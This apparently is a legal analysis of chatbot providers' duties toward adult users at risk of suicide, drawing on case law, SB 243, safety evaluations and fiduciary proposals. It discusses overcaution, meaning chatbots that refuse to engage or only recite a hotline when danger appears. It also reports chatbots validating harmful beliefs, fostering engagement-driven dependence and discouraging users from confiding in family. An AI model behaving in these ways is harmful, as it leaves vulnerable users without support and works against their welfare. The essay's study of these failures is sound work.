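Most companies and legislators rely on referring users to helplines. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that helplines reduce immediate risk for people who call, but that few people call after a search engine refers them. If chatbot referrals work no better, the crisis number that SB 243 and Article 47 require will reach many users but help only a small share of them. That would be a reason to keep the number and require other safeguards as well.

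Monitoring users more closely could reduce some of the openness that makes a chatbot useful. In a screening interview described in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, people spoke to a virtual human. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing personal information and showed more sadness than those who thought a person was operating it. Users who learn that a reviewer may read their messages, or that police may come, could start to hide their intentions. Chief Justice Lucas had the same concern about pastors in *Nally*.

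Nobody in that experiment faced the possibility of an alert, so we can only guess how much users would hold back. The risk is probably smallest with an opt-in feature, because users who don't want an alert can choose not to enroll. OpenAI warns users before it contacts anyone, which is honest and gives them a chance to reach out themselves. However, the warning also gives someone who is determined to act a chance to try to prevent the alert by saying they were joking.

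### How chatbots did in tests

OpenAI's test results improved a great deal during 2025. In October it reported that its updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Clinicians who compared 630 responses found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, the model at issue in most of the lawsuits. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built some of the new tests from cases its models were handling badly, so the failure rates do not describe ordinary use. But OpenAI wrote the standards itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 percent of answers.

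*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot products as the public uses them. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They wrote six characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow, each in two versions: one with suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit suicide plan. A language model played these characters in 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, with Character.AI (in three personas), Replika, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT's GPT-5.5 and Claude. Another model then marked every harmful behavior, such as validating a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care.

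The companion apps and Grok did worst, with at least five harmful behaviors in 77 to 93 percent of their conversations, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.5 and 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Nearly half of the GPT-5.5 and Claude conversations still contained at least one harmful behavior. Liao and colleagues regard these as isolated misjudgments. That seems a fair description of the products, but a single bad reply can matter a great deal if it comes at the wrong moment.

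GPT-5.5 did better when the danger was explicit. The share of its conversations with five or more harmful behaviors fell from 23 percent for characters with suicidal thoughts to 10 percent for those with a plan. The companion apps did worse when characters had a plan. Replika averaged 6 harmful behaviors per conversation with characters who had suicidal thoughts and 18 with those who had a plan. The companion apps also scored far lower on referring characters with suicidal thoughts to crisis services, at 5.4 percent against 82.9 percent for the general-purpose assistants. The tests took place in Singapore, so they do not prove that either company broke SB 243, but they would give a lawyer good reason to check whether one did.

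Recognizing a crisis did not guarantee a good response. Grok recognized the danger in 85 percent of its conversations and still behaved harmfully at least five times in 82.5 percent of them. A provider that relied on its detection rate to show it had taken care would therefore be leaving out how its model responds, which matters more.

The study has two main weaknesses. The characters were simulated, and the conversations were marked by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which may have been more lenient toward a closely related model. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behavior, but not how GPT-5.4 applied them.

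*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* examines a less obvious kind of failure, in conversations where nobody mentions suicide. Three researchers from the Oxford Internet Institute and three community mental health workers in London wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each one, a user asks for help with everyday tasks over 21 messages and drops five hints, such as poor sleep, lost appetite or avoiding friends. One version puts all five hints in the last message, and another spreads them through the conversation. The mental health workers decided how strongly the assistant should respond, from gently suggesting help to putting the task aside.

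| Model | Five or more harmful behaviors (Liao and colleagues) | Met the standard, hints together (Oxford) | Met the standard, hints spread out (Oxford) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 59% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 68% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 97% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | – | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | – | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 26% | 4% |
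| Replika | 76.7% | – | – |
| Character.AI | 85.0–92.5% | – | – |

GPT-5.5 fell from 59 to 3 percent when the hints were spread out, even though the user had disclosed exactly the same things. The drop is less alarming than it looks, because the model still suggested some kind of support in 71 percent of those conversations, though usually more weakly than the support workers wanted. The researchers tested the models directly, without the instructions, classifiers and memory that ChatGPT adds, so the test could not measure whether OpenAI's safety summaries help. An Anthropic model graded the replies, and Anthropic's models scored best, although one of the researchers checked 80 of the grades and agreed closely with them.

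Together, the two studies suggest that GPT-5.5 is strongest when someone states a plan and much weaker when someone is slowly getting worse. The California and New York laws have a similar gap.

### Whether fear of lawsuits makes chatbots refuse to help

Some researchers think companies have become too cautious. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that developers design chatbots to limit their own liability. A chatbot will readily discuss how to feel less sad, but once a user seems to be in danger, it refuses to engage or recites a hotline number. Someone with nobody else to talk to then loses support at the worst moment. A teenager telling someone for the first time may take the stock reply as a rejection and not try again.

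They would rather have chatbots act like the teachers, religious leaders and peers who are trained to notice warning signs of suicide, listen, and connect people with help. Such a chatbot would ask directly how serious the danger is, keep talking while it suggested options, and be open about its limits. It might let the user practice calling a crisis line. This is a more ambitious version of the "minimal duty" that Justice Kaufman would have imposed on Kenneth Nally's pastors. In return, governments might give developers a safe harbor from liability if they can show that their product follows agreed guidelines.

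The authors disclose their interest in the answer. Microsoft Research supported the work, and seven of the fourteen authors work or worked for Microsoft, which offers the Copilot chatbot and could benefit from a safe harbor. Two others work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention.

The best evidence for their view is the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, in which hotline referrals led to no calls and annoyed at least one person. The survey is not independent, since several of the same people wrote both papers. A British survey cited in the Oxford study adds some support. Of the adults who had used chatbots for their mental health, 20 percent said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11 percent said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9 percent said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

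There is little evidence that today's leading assistants abandon people in crisis. In the Singapore tests, the general-purpose assistants listened without judgment more often than the companion apps did, and referred people to help far more often. A chatbot can do both, and it can refuse to give someone information they could use to hurt themselves while continuing to talk with them. The families suing OpenAI mostly complain that ChatGPT talked too much and agreed too readily.

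Kaveladze and colleagues also offer little evidence about why companies design chatbots as they do. Fear of lawsuits could just as well lead a company to build something useful. OpenAI announced Trusted Contact about six months after Shamblin's parents sued, but it had been considering the idea since at least August 2025, so the timing doesn't show whether the lawsuit prompted it.

Defensive design may be more common in a form that doesn't involve refusing. The Oxford researchers suggest that a company can write a policy for an explicit statement of suicidal intent, test it, and defend it in court, but would find it much harder to write a rule for five passing remarks over an afternoon. A company worried about lawsuits would then handle explicit statements well and neglect passing remarks, which is roughly how GPT-5.5 performed. The researchers offer this as one of several possible explanations,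 and their data cannot confirm it.

If they are right, a safe harbor whose guidelines covered only explicit statements would protect companies for doing what they already do fairly well and give them no reason to get better at noticing someone like Han Nguyen, who told nobody at MIT that he had a plan.

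## When an AI provider would owe an adult a duty

An AI provider probably owes adult users reasonable care in how it designs its chatbot and in what the chatbot tells them. It is much less clear whether the provider must also step in when a user is in danger for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. No court appears to have decided either question in a case involving an adult user.

The closest rulings concern college students (*Nguyen* and *Regents*), a man counseled by pastors (*Nally*) and a 14-year-old boy (*Garcia*). Whether an AI provider owes a duty to an adult chatbot user has to be inferred from these rulings, and judges in different states could reach different conclusions.

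### Comparing a college with a chatbot provider

The Massachusetts and California courts considered many of the same features when they decided that colleges have a special relationship with their students. Those features support different conclusions about a companion chatbot, a general-purpose assistant that remembers earlier conversations, and a developer that only licenses its model to other companies. No court has applied them to any of the three.

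| Factor | Companion chatbot | General-purpose assistant with memory | Developer that only licenses its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger | For a duty, since users tell it about their feelings | For a duty, if its memory connects what a user said on different days | Against, since it may never receive the message |
| Dependence | For | Mixed, because people use it so differently | Against |
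| Control over the setting | For, but only within the conversation | For, but only within the conversation | Against, except for the model's training |
| Financial benefit | For, since the relationship is what the company sells | Weakly for | Weakly for, since its money comes from the provider |
| Reliance that keeps others from helping | For, if the user confides in nobody else | For, but harder to prove | Against |
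| Burden | Light for a referral, heavy for human review | The same, with many more users | Heavy for any response to a crisis |
| Autonomy and privacy | Against contacting outsiders | Against contacting outsiders | Strongly against reading another company's conversations |

The hardest question about knowledge is whether an automated flag counts if nobody reads it. In *Nguyen*, the duty begins when an employee learns of an attempt or a plan. Google could argue that none of its employees learned anything from the 38 flags on Jonathan Gavalas's account. A flag is also only a software prediction, and is often wrong.

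The Gavalas family could reply that a student who confides in a resident assistant has told the university, because the assistant works there. Similarly, a user who types a plan into a chatbot has told the software that the company provided for them to talk to. A company that replaced its human support staff with a chatbot would have a written record of every conversation, so it would be odd to say it knew less about its customers than before.

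A court's answer may depend on what the company did after its software flagged a conversation. If a reviewer read the conversation, the company had actual knowledge in the ordinary sense. Lior describes a case in which OpenAI's software flagged the account of an 18-year-old in British Columbia and staff reviewed it. OpenAI suspended the account in June 2025 without telling the police, and the user carried out a mass shooting the following February. That case concerned harm to others, but there would be no need to argue about whether the company knew what its reviewers had read.

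If nobody read the flag but the software responded to it, for example by showing a crisis line, the company would struggle to deny knowing something its own product had acted on. If the flag was only logged, a court following *Nguyen* would probably find no actual knowledge. The log would still be evidence that the company should have known, which satisfies the knowledge requirement in a case against a jailer or, since *Regents*, a California college.

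If the law ignored every unread flag, companies would benefit from not reading them. Lior warns that an overly broad duty could lead companies to stop monitoring altogether, but expects courts to reject willful blindness because the evidence of serious harm is already clear.

A family could prove that a company knew its chatbot made some suicidal people worse without proving that it knew anything about their relative. That would support a claim like Garcia's, but it would not trigger the duty in *Nguyen*. In April 2026 Judge Seeborg, who is hearing the federal suit over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about. Those risks may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*.

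Legal dependence has more to do with protection than with affection. Katherine Rosen depended on UCLA to keep her attacker out of the laboratory. Someone who loves a companion chatbot does not necessarily rely on it to keep them alive, and can close the app. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello write in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a comparison of chatbot rules in several places, that users typically know the chatbot is not a person and often use it alongside human relationships.

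People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is software. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that replied with open-ended questions. Figueroa (2026) recounts in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* that Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was only a program and still asked him to leave the room while she used it.

Users depend on the company more clearly for things they can't check. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that users have no access to a chatbot's training data or the company's monitoring, so they can't tell whether the chatbot serves their interests. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible for how its chatbot behaves, but a weaker reason to make it send help when the chatbot has behaved well.

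Control leads to a similar limit. A provider has even more power over a conversation than a college has over a classroom, since it can change the chatbot's manner or stop a role-play at any point, but it has almost no power over the room where the user is sitting. Custody requires much more control than that. Massachusetts applies its rule for jailers to anyone who takes custody of another person so as to "deprive the other of his normal opportunities for protection," a phrase the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court repeated in *Nguyen*. Offering someone a chatbot does not deprive them of those opportunities.

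A developer that only licenses its model has different control over it than the company offering it to users. Lange argues that each duty should fall on whoever holds the relevant control, so the company that sets the training goals should answer for them, and the company that decides when to monitor or intervene should answer for those decisions. This division fits *Garcia*, where the judge let the mother pursue Google as the maker of a component. Lange leaves aside cases where people download a model and run it themselves.

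Both state courts considered money in their reasoning about colleges. A chatbot subscription costs far less than tuition, but a companion app earns its money from the relationship itself. Figueroa calls this "affection as a service" and cites a man who spent $10,000 on purchases for a virtual girlfriend. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), the complaint over her daughter's death, Kristie Carrier makes a related allegation about a general-purpose assistant, that GPT-4o gathered intimate data about users' mental states and relationships and used it to keep them engaged. If a jury believed that, the benefit to the company would count for much more than an ordinary subscription fee. Benefit alone is not enough, however. A shop profits from its customers and must help one who collapses in the aisle, but it has no duty to look after them at home.

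Massachusetts judges also consider whether the plaintiff relied on the defendant in a way that kept other people from helping. That factor may favor some chatbot users more than it favored most students. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), an article for plaintiffs' lawyers, describes Sophie, a young woman who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT. Her mother does not blame ChatGPT for the death, but said it helped Sophie build "a black box" that made it harder for others to see how distressed she was. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT's humanlike design encouraged people to substitute the chatbot for human support, McGuireWoods reports.

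A person who would otherwise have told nobody loses no help by telling a chatbot. A family would therefore need evidence that the user turned to the chatbot instead of another person, such as a message in which the user mentioned calling a friend and then decided not to.

The burden depends on the safeguard, since showing a crisis number costs far less than human review. Courts would do better to weigh each safeguard separately than to let the most expensive one defeat the whole duty, which is roughly Sugarman's complaint about the Target case. A large provider has more alarms to check than a small one, but it also has more revenue to pay for checking them. A developer that licenses its model to other companies would have the heaviest burden, because it would have to read messages sent to another company's chatbot and could not directly contact the person who wrote them.

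Adults' privacy is the strongest reason for limiting any duty to contact outsiders. In *Nguyen* the justices relied on the student's own "capacity and desire to seek professional help," except in emergencies. Lior argues that a duty to warn would be easier to impose on software companies than on therapists because norms of confidentiality are weaker online. But weaker norms do not seem to justify reporting users more readily. Therapists keep confidences because people need to speak freely, and people need to speak freely to a chatbot too, even if the law protects them less. Privacy does not excuse what a company's chatbot says, though, because the company can improve the replies without telling anyone about the user.

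The strongest case for recognizing a new special relationship would therefore be a companion chatbot that someone had used for months. A general-purpose assistant with memory could come close for a user who treats it as a confidant, but not for one who uses it for spreadsheets. A developer that licenses its model to other companies is a poor candidate for such a relationship, though it may still owe users care in training the model. In California, even a companion chatbot's user would have to persuade a judge that *Nally* does not apply.

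### One user, four messages

Suppose an adult tells a companion chatbot that they feel hopeless. Later they report suicidal thoughts, then describe a plan, and finally say an attempt is under way. The chatbot replies kindly each time and does nothing to increase the danger. Assume what the software detects counts as the company's knowledge, and that SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, covers the product.

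| Rule | "I feel hopeless" | Suicidal thoughts | A stated plan | An attempt under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander rule | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| *Nguyen* | No duty | No duty | Duty to follow a protocol or help arrange clinical care, and to alert an emergency contact if the user refuses | Duty to call emergency services |
| *Nally* | No duty | No duty | No duty | Probably no duty |
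| *Garcia* (risk creation) | Duty already exists, but only for risks the app creates | Same | Same | Same |
| SB 243 | Referral only if the words express suicidal thoughts | Refer to a crisis service | Same referral | Same referral |

Only the last row comes from a law written for chatbots. The others extend rulings about colleges, pastors and a child to AI providers, so a court could disagree with any of them.

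The duty in the *Garcia* row achieves little here, even though it exists from the start, because a chatbot that made nothing worse has probably not breached a duty to control the risks it creates. Under *Nguyen*, the provider has no duty at first and then a demanding one. SB 243 falls between them because it requires an early response, but that response does not grow stronger.

The rules differ most once an attempt is under way. Under the bystander rule, the company could do nothing and avoid liability, like the law student on the pier who leaves the life ring beside her unused. In *Nguyen*, the justices quoted a Maryland court's remark that people "would be outraged" if teachers left a pupil to die after learning of the emergency. How *Nally* would apply is less certain because the pastors in that case never faced an attempt in progress. Its reasoning that knowledge of a danger does not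 create a special relationship would still apply, but a California judge might try hard to avoid following it.

A suit about a child may clarify whether SB 243 covers general-purpose assistants. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), lawyers for a 13-year-old sued Google over its Gemini chatbot on November 4, 2026, with a claim under the California law. The statute defines a companion chatbot the same way for users of all ages, so a ruling on whether Gemini meets that definition would also affect adults. Industry seems to expect the definition to apply broadly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a broadband and video trade group opposed another bill that borrowed the definition and asked legislators to use New York's narrower one.

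### If the chatbot says not to tell the family

In a variation of this case, the user says they feel hopeless and might call their sister, and the chatbot advises them not to confide in their family.

| Rule | What changes |
|---|---|
| Bystander rule | It no longer protects the company, because it covers failures to help and this advice was something the company's product did |
| *Nguyen* | The company still has no duty to contact anyone until the user states a plan, but the family can bring a separate claim about the advice |
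| *Nally* | It becomes a much weaker precedent, and California's general duty of reasonable care applies unless the judge makes an exception |
| *Garcia* (risk creation) | The duty is the same, but the family now has evidence that the company breached it |
| SB 243 | Perhaps nothing, since advice to keep quiet about hopelessness may not count as suicide or self-harm content |

The advice also strengthens the family's case on causation, because they can ask the sister, whom the user was about to call, what she would have done. If the user had never considered telling anyone, the family would have to guess whom the user might have called and what that person would have done. The advice matters more if the chatbot gave it early, when the sister would have had hours to respond, but less if the user called her anyway.

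It may also revive the duty to get help, much as a driver's duty continues after a collision. Once the user stated a plan, showing a phone number might no longer be enough if the chatbot had helped create the danger. This is the strongest argument for requiring human review or an alert in a state that has not adopted *Nguyen*, but no court has ruled on it.

In Massachusetts, a claim that the messages caused the suicide would probably fail because an "uncontrollable impulse" must follow a physical injury. The family might do better to argue that the user's reliance on the chatbot kept others from helping, which is one of the factors that create a special relationship there.

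Advice not to tell a relative is sometimes sensible. The *Nguyen* justices recognized that a student's home can be part of the problem, and a user may be right not to confide in an abusive partner. The chatbot could still suggest a friend or a doctor. A company would have much more trouble defending a chatbot that discouraged the user from telling anyone, or that presented itself as the only one who understood.

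### What Nguyen would require of a chatbot company

Universities can satisfy *Nguyen* with a handful of steps. A provider could copy most of them imperfectly.

| University's step | What a provider could do | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Start its suicide prevention protocol | Have the chatbot ask plainly about a plan, drop any role-play and explain what will happen next | A college's protocol leads to people on campus, while a provider's may involve only software |
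| Contact officials who can help arrange clinical care | Send the conversation to a trained reviewer and offer a live transfer to a crisis counselor | The provider has no counseling center and has users in many countries |
| Alert the emergency contact if the student refuses care | Message a person the user has named, or ask for a name during the conversation | Many adults will have named nobody, and there is no enrollment file to check |
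| Call the police or an ambulance in an emergency | Help the user call, ask for an address, and pass on any location it has | The account may contain only an email address, and an internet connection gives a rough location at best |
| Stop once clinicians conclude that the risk has passed | Return to normal settings after a fixed period without new warnings | The provider never hears from a clinician and cannot tell recovery from silence |

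The justices required only "reasonable measures under the circumstances," so a provider would not breach the duty by failing to send an ambulance to an address it could not find. But some of these obstacles come from the company's own choices, such as whether to ask for an emergency contact. Lior suggests that even adult users may need to designate one.

Requiring every user to name a contact would shut out some of the people who most need to talk, because they have nobody to name. It would be better to invite users to name someone when they first mention suicidal thoughts. They may still be able to judge who would be helpful then, and could choose a friend over the partner they had just argued with. Similarly, a provider could ask for an address only when someone says an attempt is under way, which would avoid keeping a location record for every user.

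The number of users is a harder problem. A provider could follow the threshold in *Nguyen* and have people review only stated plans and attempts, while software responds to everything else. Even then, a company as large as OpenAI could face more cases in a week than all American universities see in a year, and some would be jokes or fiction. The reviewers' task would be more manageable if, like the deans in *Nguyen*, they only had to decide whether a person had seriously stated a plan.

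### Treating AI companies as fiduciaries

Several legal and ethics scholars base providers' responsibilities on their relationship with users, even before a crisis. The most common proposal is to treat AI companies as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, must put another person's interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) attributes this obligation to the imbalance in expertise, which the fiduciary could use to take advantage of the client.

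Lange gives the fullest account of this duty for AI assistants. Some relationships, such as a trustee's, are fiduciary by legal category. Others become fiduciary because of how the parties behave, and Lange puts AI companies in this group. Lange argues that a company that designs a chatbot to express concern for users and invite their reliance has undertaken to act in their interest, even if it promises nothing in a contract. The case is stronger if the chatbot was built for support or advice, invites personal disclosures, and is used for a long time. On this test, a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months can qualify, as can a companion chatbot.

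Four duties follow: loyalty, care, good faith and candor. A trustee who puts a client's money into a business the trustee owns has breached the duty of loyalty even if the investment makes a profit. Lange applies the same reasoning to companies that train a chatbot to keep people talking when that conflicts with users' welfare. They would be in breach even if no one came to harm.

The duty of care would matter most to someone who is getting worse without mentioning suicide. Lange argues that a fiduciary cannot escape responsibility by staying ignorant of what it could have found out. A provider would have to look for patterns that a user is unlikely to notice, such as a delusion growing over several weeks. Under *Nguyen*, by contrast, a dean need not look for intentions that a student has not stated. The difference is partly justified, since the provider already holds the conversations, while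 the dean would have to pry.

This duty would also require closer surveillance. Lange acknowledges that being able to detect harm gives the company more power over users, and proposes that outside reviewers check how the company decides what monitoring is feasible. The review would constrain the company but would not give users control over whether the company studies their conversations.

A fiduciary duty may even make it harder for an AI company to call for help. Lawyers and doctors owe their clients confidentiality as well as care, so a user could argue that a loyal company would never message their sister about the crisis. The company would need to decide whether loyalty means doing what the user wants during the crisis or what they would want after recovering. Courts have long dealt with such conflicts in fiduciary law, but resolving them usually depends on a professional who knows the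 client.

Lange also writes about how companies should organize themselves and does not propose a new way for families to sue. A California judge might be reluctant to accept that a warm manner amounts to an undertaking, given how little weight the *Nally* majority gave the church's counseling guide. Lior notes that the older proposal to treat technology companies as "information fiduciaries" has not been widely adopted. Its critics include Lina Khan and David Pozen, who argued in 2019 that such duties would conflict with the companies' structure, would be hard to enforce at scale, and could displace stronger regulation. Lange tries to avoid these objections by covering only long-running use of AI assistants, but the conflict with the company's commercial interests remains. Lange accepts that a company must stop the activity if it cannot remove or neutralize the conflict.

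Huntington (2025), in *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, describes AI companionship as a new kind of relationship and argues that regulators can learn from how family law treats intimate relationships. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, an account of this work, says that users get "the emotional texture of a service without any of its safeguards," because malpractice law governs therapists and an AI companion is not a therapist. Huntington also notes that people accept regulation more readily for minors than for adults, which fits California's recent laws. Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, emphasizes that large companies design companions to maximize profit and collect data, and that the most vulnerable users are the most susceptible to manipulation and dependence. These articles make a good case that adults need protection from exploitation,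 but they give less guidance on what a provider that has exploited nobody must do when a user discloses a suicide plan.

### Tool, custodian or facilitator

Arguments about chatbot companies range about as widely as the older arguments about colleges did.

On one view, a chatbot is a tool, and its provider owes a suicidal user no more duty than the maker of a notebook owes someone who writes a suicide note in it. Adults are free to read, write and talk about death without a company monitoring them. Under the no-rescue rule, strangers generally have no duty to help one another, and a company is a stranger to nearly all of its users.

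Companies also defend this view by disputing causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in the suit over the death of Adam Raine, who was 16, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. As in the Gavalas case, those referrals do not excuse the replies between them, but they make it harder to say that the company ignored the danger.

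Unlike a notebook, a chatbot replies, and even the makers of ordinary tools must design them with reasonable care. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to a tool. The tool position is much stronger if it accepts that a provider is liable for harm its chatbot causes and denies only a duty to rescue users. That is close to the combined effect of *Nally* and *Garcia*. Under that rule, a user who has told only a chatbot about a suicide plan has no right to any response beyond the hotline number that some states require.

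At the other extreme, a provider could have a duty like a hospital's or a jailer's to watch for danger and prevent it. The best argument for this duty is that nobody else has so complete a view of what the user is going through. The software is available at any hour, can notice changes over months, and can act within seconds. A person in a psychotic episode may be unable to look after themselves, and a duty that depends on their asking for help would protect them least during the episode.

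But a custodian owes a duty because it has taken away someone's freedom. The judge in *Garcia* rejected the argument that control over an app amounts to custody, even when the user is a child. A provider that had to prevent suicide would have to watch everyone closely and call the police often, or refuse to serve people with a history of mental illness. Lior adds that an overly broad duty could give governments access to sensitive conversations and might sometimes raise constitutional problems over searches.

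A narrower duty makes sense for products that offer treatment. Advocate Magazine reports that Dartmouth researchers tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 106 adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Symptoms of depression fell by 51 percent on average, but the researchers concluded that the chatbot still needed clinicians to oversee it. A company that sells such a product and promises clinical monitoring has taken on a professional role, and a court could reasonably hold it to professional standards. That duty would come from what the company offered, so it would not extend to every chatbot that a depressed person uses.

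The third possibility is to adapt Bickel and Lake's facilitator. A provider in this role would be honest about what the chatbot is and what it can't do. It would design the chatbot not to feed delusions or encourage users to withdraw from other people, and would help them reach a person easily. The user would decide whom to involve, until a stated plan or an attempt called for the provider to do more. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, similarly favors design rules, transparency, user choice and defaults that respect privacy.

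Fraser and colleagues propose a broader responsibility, a general and open-ended duty of care. They sort existing rules into limits on harmful content, measures against unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and procedures that hold companies accountable, and they find none that combines all three well. Australia's online safety code has strong content limits and accountability but could do more about relationships, while OpenAI's own policies address relationships well but have little outside accountability. Fraser and colleagues favor a general duty because even rules that combined all three would leave companies with great power over users' emotional lives.

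An open-ended duty can cover harms that a list of specific requirements misses. For example, a company can comply with SB 243 while its chatbot tells a manic user that he is a prophet. However, a company cannot tell in advance what a jury will think was reasonable, and may protect itself by refusing to discuss anything painful. Bickel and Lake never fully answered this objection. It would also be hard to decide how much responsibility a user should share when they are too ill to use the information or help on offer.

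Courts could reduce both problems by treating the chatbot's replies differently from outside intervention. For replies, they could apply an ordinary duty of reasonable care from the first message, because the company controls and can test its product. For contacting someone else, they could use *Nguyen*'s fixed triggers of a stated plan or a known attempt, so that companies would know when they had to act and users would know when they might lose their privacy. The duty covering replies would provide most of the protection for users who are too ill to share responsibility. It could be modeled on the English disability rule in *Abrahart*, which requires a university to plan for common difficulties before a particular student encounters them. A provider could likewise design its chatbot never to claim to be conscious or divine, without first identifying manic users.
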